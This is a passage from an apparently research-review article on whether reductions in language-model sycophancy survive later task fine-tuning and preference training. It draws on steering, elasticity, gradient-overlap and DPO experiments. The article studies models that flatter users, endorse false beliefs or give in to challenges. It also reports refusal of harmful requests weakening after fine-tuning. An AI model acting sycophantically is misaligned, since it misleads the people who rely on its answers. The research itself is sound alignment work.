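The steering directions were also similar in Gemma (cosine similarity 0.84) but not in Llama (−0.11). In Llama, adjusting the two directions separately reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the separation in Llama could come from differences between the two sets of conversations other than the kind of sycophancy. However, the same sets produced almost no separation in Gemma.

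Having separate directions for different forms of sycophancy means that a correction could fail for one form and hold for another. It doesn't by itself make a correction durable, since later training could disturb each direction as easily as it disturbs the one for refusal.

### Drifting back towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an "elasticity" account based on the amount of training data behind each behaviour. A language model can serve as a compressor. A text to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so learning to predict a dataset is the same as learning to compress it. A model of limited size compressing several datasets together does best overall by fitting the largest one most closely. The pretraining dataset is far larger than the one used for alignment, which trains a model to behave as people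 want.

Now suppose that someone adds a small third dataset. The fit to both of the earlier ones gets worse, but by very different amounts:

loss of fit to alignment data ≈ k × loss of fit to pretraining data

k = size of pretraining data / size of alignment data

If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the alignment data loses roughly 10,000 times as much, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs connected end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer spring, which represents the larger dataset, stretches less. A small amount of later training should therefore move the model back towards how it behaved before alignment.

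The theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, whereas fine-tuning often uses only the newest one. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

They tested the idea in two ways. In one experiment, they fine-tuned three Llama base models and saved each at three points. They then trained earlier copies on responses from later ones, and later copies on responses from earlier ones. The later copies had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the margin ranged from substantial (0.167 against 0.235) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions used different target texts, so the earlier copies' responses may simply have been easier to predict.

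The claim that more deeply aligned models revert faster is based on the other experiment. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either writing positive film reviews or giving safe replies. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. Models that had seen more of the desired examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. The early fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

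This support is weaker than it may seem, because a model that starts with a better score can lose more, and because the later data directly opposed the earlier data, whereas Alpaca and Dolly do not directly oppose refusal training. The result also seems to conflict with the theorem, which on its face implies that alignment from a larger dataset should be harder to undo. "Deeper" also has a different meaning in the work on opening words, where Qi and colleagues trained a model to return to a refusal even after a harmful beginning. That model lost less of its safety during harmless fine-tuning than the original model did. Training on more examples and controlling each response more thoroughly may therefore have opposite effects on durability.

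Bach and colleagues looked for the drift directly by measuring how far their fine-tuned models were from the pretrained and aligned versions. After training on random Dolly examples, the Qwen model was closer to the pretrained version (a KL divergence of 0.15, against 0.23 from the aligned one). The Llama model remained much closer to the aligned version (0.11, against 0.55 from the pretrained one), even though its refusals had weakened too. In both models, training on the examples with the largest gradients moved them closer to the pretrained version and weakened refusal more.

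For sycophancy, the effect of returning to pretraining behaviour is less clear. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, base models followed a suggestion at the top of the prompt more often than their post-trained versions did, but mostly kept their answers when the user only objected. A full return to pretraining behaviour would therefore raise the sycophancy score for suggestions and lower the one for objections.

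A corrected model could also revert only as far as its state just before the correction. The elasticity argument applies to any pair of large and small datasets, and a correction of a few thousand examples is usually small even compared with the rest of post-training. Later fine-tuning should therefore undo the correction first, leaving the ordinary post-trained model with whatever sycophancy it had. This version of the argument is more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a corrected model briefly.

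### Sycophancy and refusal in the same models

If sycophancy and refusal depended on the same mechanism, reducing one should reliably change the other. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* with three Qwen3.5 base models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic responses mixed with 1,000 ordinary instruction examples. In some runs, they also added a fixed vector associated with sycophancy to the model's activations during training. The vector produced part of the sycophancy needed to match the examples, so the weights had to change less. Once the vector was removed, the model was less sycophantic than one fine-tuned the same way without it.

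In the largest model, the number of sycophantic responses to 400 test prompts fell from 345 to 131, a drop of 62%. The model refused 242 of 296 harmful requests, up from 237. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 percentage points and refusals fell by 7. Reversing the vector made all three models more sycophantic and had little consistent effect on refusal. Random vectors sometimes improved refusal just as much, so the small gain in the largest model may have had nothing to do with sycophancy.

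The two behaviours were more closely linked when users put pressure on the model. The researchers added a few sentences to each harmful request, appealing to the model's loyalty or expressing disappointment at refusals. The table shows how often the models then refused.

| Model | Base | After sycophantic fine-tuning | Same fine-tuning with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 65.2% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
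| 9B | 90.9% | 65.5% | 80.1% |
| 35B | 91.9% | 64.2% | 90.5% |

Learning to be sycophantic made the models much easier to pressure, at least in the two larger sizes, and limiting the sycophancy restored much of their resistance. These runs used stronger vectors than the earlier test, and Wang and colleagues describe the settings as exploratory. In the smallest model, refusals of harmful requests made without pressure also rose at the stronger setting, from 41.9% to 75.7%, so the improvement there was not specific to pressure.

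The experiment limited how much sycophancy a model learned rather than correcting a model that was already sycophantic. Wang and colleagues call the reduction persistent because it remains after they remove the vector, but they did not test whether it survives further training.

Their base models also complicate the elasticity account of refusal. Before any of this fine-tuning, the three models refused 41.9%, 87.2% and 88.9% of the plain harmful requests. The two larger models would therefore lose little of their ability to refuse if they drifted back toward their pretrained behavior, whereas the older Llama-2 base model had complied with most harmful requests.

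Truthfulness and refusal can even move in opposite directions. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3-8B towards truthful answers. At a moderate strength, its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose from 14.4% to 20.2%, while its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.8% to 27.9%. The researchers traced the conflict to attention heads that contribute both to false answers and to refusals. The result is a reason for caution in comparing refusal with resistance to sycophancy, although truthfulness is not the same as the latter. Later training that weakens a model's refusals need not make it more willing to endorse a user's mistakes.

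### What each account implies for a corrected model

The three explanations lead to different expectations about what happens when a corrected model goes through later training.

| If the correction mainly changed | Expected rebound | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The opening words | Largest where giving way starts with a stock apology; small if later training leaves the openings alone | Sycophancy returns although the openings have hardly changed |
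| A few internal directions | Forms that share a direction return together; forms with separate directions can return one at a time | Sycophancy returns with no shift along the directions |
| A thin layer of behaviour over much larger training data | The model returns first to its behaviour before the correction, then towards that of the base model | Unrelated later training leaves the correction intact, or moves the model towards neither earlier state |

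The prediction in the middle row is the most specific because it differs between models. If later training disturbs the directions that Baez and colleagues found, factual and opinion sycophancy should rise together in Gemma-3-12B, but in Llama-3.1-8B one could rise without the other. Testing this would require measuring both kinds of sycophancy in every cell of the two-by-two design.

Elasticity is harder to test by varying the size of the correction. The theorem suggests that a correction with 10,000 examples should outlast one with 1,000, but in the experiments the models with more training lost their gains faster. A clearer test would use two measures of sycophancy, one on which the base model scores higher and one on which the post-trained model does. After enough later training, a model drifting towards its pretrained behaviour should follow suggestions at the top of a prompt more often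 and yield to bare objections less often. If it did both more often, it would more likely be returning to its state before the correction, or learning sycophancy from the new data.

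## What later task fine-tuning does to sycophancy

No published experiment appears to have trained a model against sycophancy, fine-tuned it on ordinary task data such as mathematics, code, instructions or customer-service conversations, and then measured its sycophancy again. The evidence is therefore all indirect, and comes either from models that had not been trained against sycophancy or from changes to other behaviours.

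*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering? Behavioural Recovery Without Weight-Edit Reversal* (2026) comes closest in design. The researchers edited the weights of five instruction-tuned models, either to stop them refusing requests or to make their replies shorter. They then fine-tuned all the weights, using both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and checked separately whether the new behaviour and the weight edit had survived. They found that the old behaviour can return while the edit stays in place. If the same is true of sycophancy, the correction from pinpoint tuning could stop working after later training even if the 64 heads it tuned kept their weights.

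In that experiment's later training, about 0.1% of the examples opposed the edit that stopped refusals, because the researchers wanted some pressure against it. The equivalent for sycophancy would be 3,000 support conversations, with the agent giving in to a customer who is wrong in three of them. Real support logs could easily contain that many.

### How unrelated data can change sycophancy

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss L on the new task. Sycophancy can change as a side effect if some of the same weights influence it. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights θ by

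Δθ = −η ∇L

so a sycophancy score S changes by about

ΔS ≈ ∇S · Δθ = −η (∇S · ∇L)

Here ∇L lists how fast the task loss would change with a small increase in each weight, and ∇S does the same for sycophancy. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, learning the task reduces sycophancy. If it is negative, learning the task increases sycophancy, and if it is zero, a small step makes no difference. (S has to be a smooth quantity, such as the average probability of endorsing a wrong claim, because a count of flips changes in jumps.)

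Fine-tuning on an unrelated task may still affect sycophancy, because most fine-tuning data, like the tests for sycophancy, has a user who wants something and an assistant who tries to provide it. The gradients of real tasks are not random. If they were, one might expect almost no effect, since two random directions in a model with a billion weights typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.00003 in magnitude.

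A toy model with two weights shows how the overlap can matter. Let u be how much the model relies on what the user says, and w how much it relies on working out the answer itself. Suppose that

S = 0.10 + 0.15u

Before the correction, u is 2, so S is 40%. The correction lowers u to 0 and S to 10%. In both models, w starts at 0.

Now tune the corrected model to mark homework, using data in which the student is always right. The model can get the marks right by trusting the student or by solving the problem, so let the loss depend on the sum of the weights:

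L = ½(u + w − 2)²

At the start, ∇L is (−2, −2) and ∇S is (0.15, 0), so their dot product is −0.30. With η = 0.1, the first step raises S from 10% to 13%. Both weights keep rising by equal amounts until each reaches 1, where S is 25%. Training has then undone half of the correction, even though the model could have learned the task equally well with u still at 0.

If the data contains only problems and no student answers, the loss is ½(w − 2)², so only w changes and S stays at 10%. The last row of the table adds incorrect student answers to the marking data, which adds a second term, ½(w − u − 2)², to that data's loss. The two terms' effects on u then cancel out.

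| Later task | ∇L at the start | S after one step | S at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking, student always right | (−2, −2) | 13% | 25% |
| Problems with no student's answer | (0, −2) | 10% | 10% |
| Marking, student sometimes wrong | (0, −4) | 10% | 10% |

The first task doesn't change the uncorrected model's weights. Its u is already 2, so it can mark the homework by relying on the student, and its loss is zero. An experimenter who tuned only that model would conclude that the task had no effect on sycophancy, even though the same task removed half of the correction in the other model.

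In a real model, the gradients change during training, so the total effect is the sum of many small ones, and a task that is harmless at first may not stay harmless. Common optimisers also rescale the step for each weight, which changes the overlap. A developer could still estimate the dot product before fine-tuning, using a few hundred sycophancy questions and a sample of the task data.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports an experiment much like the homework example. The researchers trained Gemma 2B Instruct on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always offered a correct solution. The model learned to praise the user, confirm the solution and then work through the problem, but it also confirmed solutions that were wrong. Telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced this side effect with most of the prompts tested, both on the same task and on others,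 presumably because the instruction then explained the agreement.

### Neutral task data

Some task training seems to leave sycophancy almost unchanged. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tracked how often OLMo-3-7B changed its answers when challenged (its flip rate) during post-training. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly at first, and challenged each answer in 11 ways. The flip rate was 32% before the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and remained stable through it.

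This shows that sycophancy survived task training, but not that a correction would. If the overlap between the gradients is close to zero, task training should preserve a low sycophancy score as well as a high one. But the overlap has to be close to zero at the corrected model's weights, and the homework example shows that a test on an uncorrected model doesn't guarantee this.

Fine-tuning on ordinary-looking responses had more effect. Blank and colleagues fine-tuned the post-SFT OLMo checkpoint, which had a flip rate of 12%, on the preferred responses from the developers' preference data. Only 4% of that data was multi-turn. A search found just 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, and the assistant did not give way to a false claim in any of them. The flip rate still rose, though by less than half as much as it did under preference training on the full pairs, which raised it to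 32%. Data that looks neutral on inspection can therefore raise sycophancy by several points. Yang and colleagues also found that SFT generally brought the largest single increase in sycophancy in the open models they followed.

Training settings also matter, since the learning rate multiplies the whole effect in the formula. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that when researchers choose settings with retention in mind, SFT causes much less forgetting than earlier comparisons suggested. Qwen2.5-7B learned three tasks one after another, starting with science questions and tool use, without catastrophic forgetting of the earlier ones. These tasks involved skills, and a model's resistance to a mistaken user may not persist in the same way. Still, the result suggests that a single durability test with a high learning rate could make a sycophancy correction look more fragile than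 it is.

The length of later training may also affect what it damages. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning quickly suppressed earlier behaviour, but the internal features behind that behaviour deteriorated only after much longer training. If a sycophancy correction followed this pattern, it could stop working early in fine-tuning even though the model retained what it had learned.

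Fine-tuning on neutral data could also change the flip rate by changing how confident a model is in its answers. One small experiment, in Sahoo's *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), gives little sign of this. After Qwen3-8B was tuned on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, went from 0.097 to 0.099. Rewarding another copy for agreeing with planted wrong answers raised the error only to 0.103, a difference that chance could explain. Sahoo did not measure how often either model gave in to users.

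### Data with a friendly style

A company that tunes a model for customer service or companionship often wants it to sound friendly as well. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of tone alone. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT chats. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o.

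They tested each model after two passes through the data, on trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medical questions. The original models had error rates of between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. The warm models made more errors on every task, with average increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. (The paper's abstract quotes a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.)

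The researchers also added remarks to the questions, such as a statement of the user's feelings or a wrong answer that the user believed.

| What the user added | Extra errors in the warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models were about 7 points less accurate even when the user expressed no belief, so only roughly 4 of the 11 points reflect sycophancy, meaning a greater tendency to agree with the user's false belief. The rest is a general loss of accuracy on open-ended questions.

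To check whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on "cold" versions of the replies, which were direct and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the original to 3 points above it. The models trained for warmth refused plainly harmful requests about as often as before. Sycophancy can therefore rise during later training that barely changes refusal, which is another reason not to use one as a measure of the other.

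Without any fine-tuning, a friendly system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. It reduced Qwen's performance by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. A new system prompt, like a new template, can therefore account for part of an apparent rebound in sycophancy.

A smaller, informal replication compared several answer styles. The experimenter took 2,500 opening questions from ShareGPT, generated new answers with GPT-4o, and trained separate models on different versions of those answers. The model trained on the plain answers was the control. The training data also included 250 harmful requests with refusals, so that weaker refusals would not distort the comparison. The experimenter then tested the models in a scripted ten-step conversation with a user who became increasingly delusional.

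The warm model went along with the user more than the control did, and the cold model did so less. Adding a compliment before unchanged answers seemed to make the model slightly worse, while adding emojis made no clear difference. The test used only nine scripts, and the experimenter read the transcripts and found smaller differences between the models than the scores showed. The replication also failed to reproduce the effect of false beliefs on factual questions. A user's wrong suggestion improved about as many answers as it made worse. The replication did not use the original code and data, so the replication itself may be at fault.

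Scores from such conversations are hard to interpret because a judge may count friendliness itself as sycophancy. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a stricter rule under which a response is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the response less accurate or less independent, so warmth alone doesn't qualify. The false-belief test comes close to meeting this rule because it counts wrong answers.

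In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth is the main cause of such declines. They enlarged the ShareGPT dataset to 15,870 conversations and trained a control model on the unaltered replies. The control model generally lost at least as much accuracy as the warm model. On common misconceptions, for example, both versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74% to 65%.

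The sycophancy test used 900 survey questions about opinions. The table shows the percentage of answers that sided with the user, and about 50% is again neutral. In the "varied tone" versions, the tone depended on the topic. The "task data" was a separate set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, and 14.6% of them dealt directly with sycophancy.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
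|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 93.6 | 95.7 |
| ShareGPT, original replies | 95.8 | 95.9 | 97.9 |
| ShareGPT, warm | 96.4 | 95.6 | 97.0 |
| ShareGPT, varied tone | 94.7 | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| Task data, warm | 96.3 | 93.6 | 94.4 |
| Task data, varied tone | 90.4 | 92.1 | 94.4 |

Training on the original replies raised sycophancy by about 2 points in two of the models, or about 20 questions each. Training on warm replies had no larger effect. But the models already sided with the user on nearly every question, so the test could detect little further increase. It also measured agreement with opinions, while Ibrahim and colleagues had tested facts. The challenge to their findings is therefore stronger on accuracy than on sycophancy.

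The two studies' findings on emotion also conflict. Shi and colleagues found that emotional remarks reduced sycophancy on these surveys, usually by 3 points or less.

Model size might explain why some of the results differ. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on their three largest models, while Shi and colleagues used models with roughly 8 billion parameters. Small models may get worse after almost any fine-tuning on these conversations, while larger ones may get worse mainly when the replies are warm. Nobody has tested this directly.

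The task data is more relevant to durability. Training Llama on sycophancy examples with firm replies lowered its sycophancy score by about 6 points. Using warm replies written by GPT-4o to the same prompts didn't change the score. GPT-4o may have disagreed less clearly when told to be warm, which would have made the examples less effective. A company that rewrites all its training data in a friendly voice could weaken any anti-sycophancy examples in it the same way.

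Friendly data may not have this effect if it also contains conflict. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, compared sets of 1,431 conversations. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on a standard collection of empathetic dialogues, 75.0% of jailbreaks succeeded, up from 40.0%. After it was trained on conversations with blunt, sceptical users, 36.0% succeeded. When the training data paired disagreeable users with warm, calming replies, all four models tested became warmer and safer. The study measured safety, not sycophancy, but the pattern resembles the homework example, where adding students who are wrong protected the correction.

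### Openly sycophantic data

When the training replies are sycophantic, becoming more sycophantic reduces the task loss, so one would expect sycophancy to rebound. Training on 1,000 sycophantic replies was enough to make Wang and colleagues' largest model sycophantic on most prompts.

Fine-tuning on sycophantic data about one subject can also make a model more sycophantic on others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes models that were trained to be sycophantic when giving medical advice and then tested in four other domains. Sycophancy in those domains rose roughly linearly with medical sycophancy on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. A company that fine-tunes a model on such data for one product, after its sycophancy has been reduced, should therefore expect it to become more sycophantic in other domains too, and could estimate by how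 much.

Few companies would deliberately collect examples of sycophancy, but support transcripts in which staff concede to mistaken customers would contain them. How quickly a corrected model relearns sycophancy from such examples is also evidence of whether the correction removed the tendency.

### Trained behaviour that resists change

Some trained behaviour is hard to change. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tested two models on content moderation, asking them to remove or allow medical claims and social media posts. The researchers recorded each model's decisions without a policy, then tried to impose a looser or stricter one, either through the system prompt or by training a low-rank adapter on labelled examples. The table shows how often each method changed a decision that the researchers counted as conflicting with the new policy.

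| Model, topic and policy | System prompt | Adapter | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical, looser | 69.4% | 33.1% | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical, stricter | 10.2% | 45.2% | 1,500 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hate speech, looser | 50.9% | 60.6% | 1,500 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hate speech, stricter | 48.0% | 21.3% | 1,500 |
| Mistral-7B, medical, looser | 80.0% | 59.0% | 527 |
| Mistral-7B, medical, stricter | 67.4% | 49.5% | 515 |
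| Mistral-7B, hate speech, looser | 73.4% | 64.0% | 1,500 |
| Mistral-7B, hate speech, stricter | 58.1% | 11.6% | 1,500 |

In six of the eight cases, the adapter changed fewer decisions than the prompt did. This is evidence that a little fine-tuning does not always overturn earlier training, but several of the results have simpler explanations. Three of the six adapters were trained on only about 500 examples because the researchers ran out of data, and for the looser medical policy, most of those examples were labelled for removal.

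Llama's low overall figure under the stricter hate-speech policy could reflect the scoring more than any resistance in the model. Its adapter changed 75.0% of decisions on hate speech and 79.2% on offensive posts, but only 5.1% on posts that the dataset labels as neither. The policy called for removing slurs, derogatory language and offensive content, so it may have been right to leave harmless posts up.

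The more useful analysis in Barreto and colleagues' paper compares the gradients of the adapter's individual training examples with those of the test cases, using a measure close to the dot product in the formula above. The decisions that didn't change tended to have the least overlap. In six of the eight conditions, the measure ranked a changed decision above an unchanged one at least 85% of the time, though for Mistral on the looser medical policy it did no better than guessing. This is some evidence that gradient overlap predicts which behaviour later training will alter.

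None of these decisions involved a user's opinion, so the study provides no direct evidence about sycophancy. The behaviour that resisted change also came from each model's entire earlier training, not from a short correction at the end. If similar inertia applies to sycophancy, it could just as well preserve the model's original habit of agreeing with the user.

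## What later preference training does to sycophancy

Preference training can act on sycophancy more directly than task fine-tuning does. It makes high-scoring responses more likely, and people sometimes give higher scores to responses that agree with them. When the scores favour agreement, the training works against any earlier correction for sycophancy. Researchers have so far measured this effect only in models that had never been corrected, so only theory and indirect evidence indicate how much of a correction would survive.

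### What raters and preference models favour

Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters favoured agreement with the user in a public dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a logistic regression predicted from those labels which response the rater had preferred. The regression was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also raised that probability.

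On a set of 266 common misconceptions, the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favoured the sycophantic responses, since each was the best of 4,096 samples and the corrections gave no explanation. When the corrections explained the mistake, the preference model usually scored them higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

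Training against a preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But using the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model made repeated mistakes less common. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

### When optimization increases agreement

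Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training should make a model more sycophantic. They start from the usual objective, which balances reward against distance from the starting model:

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

A larger β means stronger optimization. If training could reach the best possible solution, each response y to a given prompt would end up with probability

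p_new(y) = p_start(y) × e^(β × reward of y) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new model gives the same responses as the starting model, but with more weight on those that score well.

Now let A be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The probability of agreement changes by

change = Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's own responses, and it is positive when the agreeing ones tend to carry more of the exponential weight. For weak optimization, the formula simplifies to

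change ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is the starting model's probability of agreeing. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 for a model that agrees 40% of the time and 0.09 for one that agrees 10% of the time. A corrected model therefore moves more slowly at first, because it produces fewer agreeing responses for the training to reinforce.

Under strong optimization, the type of response with the lower average reward can still become more common. Suppose that every correcting response has a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 4. Agreeing earns less on average (0.4 against 1), so weak optimization reduces it. At β = 1, however, the average exponential weight is about 6.4 for agreeing responses and 2.7 for correcting ones, so agreement rises. A short trial of preference training could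 therefore show agreement falling when a longer run would increase it.

The reward gap comes from the raters' choices. In the standard model of comparisons, if raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one with probability q, the learned reward has to favour the agreeing one by log(q / (1 − q)). The reward gap is the average of this value over pairs, and it can favour one kind of response even when raters choose the other more often. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth. They prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average gap is about −0.09, which slightly favours correction.

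Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then sampled several responses from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts whose rewards favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This selection doesn't change the model's weights, so it tests the effect of the reward more than the effect of training.

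### A corrected model under the same pressure

The theorem holds for any starting model, so it can be applied to a corrected one. The exact result for a single prompt is easiest to read in odds, p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (average e^(β × reward) for agreeing / average e^(β × reward) for correcting)

If agreeing always earns a fixed bonus d, the ratio in brackets is e^(βd), and training adds βd to the log-odds of agreement, whatever the starting point. The table applies this to the invented models from the two-by-two design, which start at 40% and 10% agreement.

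| Shift in log-odds | Uncorrected | Corrected | Gap, in points | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20% | 4% | 16 | 53% |
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 30 | 100% |
| 1 | 64% | 23% | 41 | 137% |
| 3 | 93% | 69% | 24 | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 5 | 16% |

The uncorrected model's odds of agreeing are six times the corrected model's in every row, so the correction survives completely when measured by odds, but its practical benefit does not. A moderate shift widens the percentage-point gap between the models because the uncorrected model is in the middle of the range, where percentages change fastest. With a shift of 3, the retained effect is still 80%, but the corrected model now agrees with mistaken users more often than the original model did before any of this training. By a shift of 5, both models nearly always agree with them.

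The top row shows that preference training can also make the correction matter less by discouraging sycophancy in both models.

A larger initial reduction in sycophancy survives later training much better. If that training raised the log-odds of agreeing by 3, a model that agrees only 1% of the time would reach 17%, while one that starts at 10% would reach 69%.

These figures assume that the model has the same chance of giving in on every question. A score of 10% could also mean that it always gives in on a tenth of the questions and never on the rest. Then p(1 − p) is zero for every question, and the score stays at 10% however strong the optimization. Predicting how well a correction will last therefore requires the probability of giving in on each question. Even those probabilities may not be enough, because the theorem treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights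 for all of them, so training on some prompts can introduce sycophancy on others.

At the ideal optimum, the result depends only on the reward and the frozen copy in the KL penalty, and the weights at which training began drop out. If a developer reuses a copy saved before the correction, the corrected model ends up exactly where the uncorrected one does, at 64% for a shift of 1, and the retained effect is zero. (Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so some of the correction might remain.)

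### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

The theory so far suggests checking preference data for pairs in which the agreeing response wins. That check would have given no warning of the rise that Blank and colleagues found in OLMo-3-7B, whose flip rate went from 12% to 32% during DPO. (Their challenges said or implied that the answer was wrong without naming another.)

If anything, the preference data seemed to discourage sycophancy. A language model judged how far each response endorsed the user's stance, and chosen and rejected responses agreed with users about equally often overall. In pairs where exactly one response endorsed a claim, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time when the claim was false and 87.3% of the time when it was true.

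They traced the rise to the models that had written the responses. In about half of OLMo's 260,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model has a flip rate of 13.6% and the smaller one 0.6%. DPO trains the student to move towards the chosen model and away from the rejected one, so what it learns should depend on how the two differ. If training rewards a response by log(p_chosen model / p_rejected model), the reward for giving in to a challenge is roughly

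log(flip rate of the chosen model / flip rate of the rejected model)

To test this, they trained 15 students from the same SFT checkpoint with different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' flip rates (R² = 0.76). The table shows six of the runs. Each student started with a flip rate of 12.5%.

| Chosen model (flip rate) | Rejected model (flip rate) | Log-ratio | Student's flip rate |
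|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-3B (26.3%) | 0.5 | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

(The paper's text gives 35% for the first student and its appendix 38.1%.)

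In the second row, the student became far more sycophantic than either of its teachers. In the third, the student's sycophancy did not change, although the chosen model gives in almost half the time. The fourth row fits the explanation badly, because the student's flip rate doubled even though its teachers have nearly the same rate, with the chosen one slightly lower. The chosen model there is the larger and more capable of the two, as it is in most of the runs that raised sycophancy, so some other difference between strong and weak models may have contributed to the increase. Choosing two teachers with similar flip rates, as Blank and colleagues recommend, may not be enough to prevent such increases.

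Swapping the original teachers is not a complete cure, despite the result in the last row. The student still gave in to 81.7% of challenges that named a specific wrong answer. Its accuracy on a broad knowledge test was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% with the original labels, partly because it more often ran out of space before giving an answer.

The effect also appears with methods other than DPO. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad examples (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) produced flip rates between 32% and 45%. Some of the higher figures are unreliable because the models often failed to give a readable answer, but the ORPO model reached 44% with almost no such failures. SFT on the chosen responses alone reached only 21%.

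The researchers also failed to remove the cause by filtering the training pairs. They ranked the pairs by how closely the difference in the model's activations between the chosen and rejected responses matched the change that DPO had made. The technique's developers had used it to reduce a different unwanted behaviour by 63% by dropping 30,000 pairs. Here, dropping 60,000 had little effect. A second technique selected the 25,000 pairs expected to most encourage giving in to pressure, but training on them raised sycophancy less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random pairs.

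Training on larger random subsets of the pairs written by the two Qwen models produced higher flip rates. The rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 17.9% with 20,000 and 27.3% with 50,000, and it took about 75,000 to match the full DPO run. Removing 70% of the dataset at random could therefore leave sycophancy just as high.

### What this means for a small earlier correction

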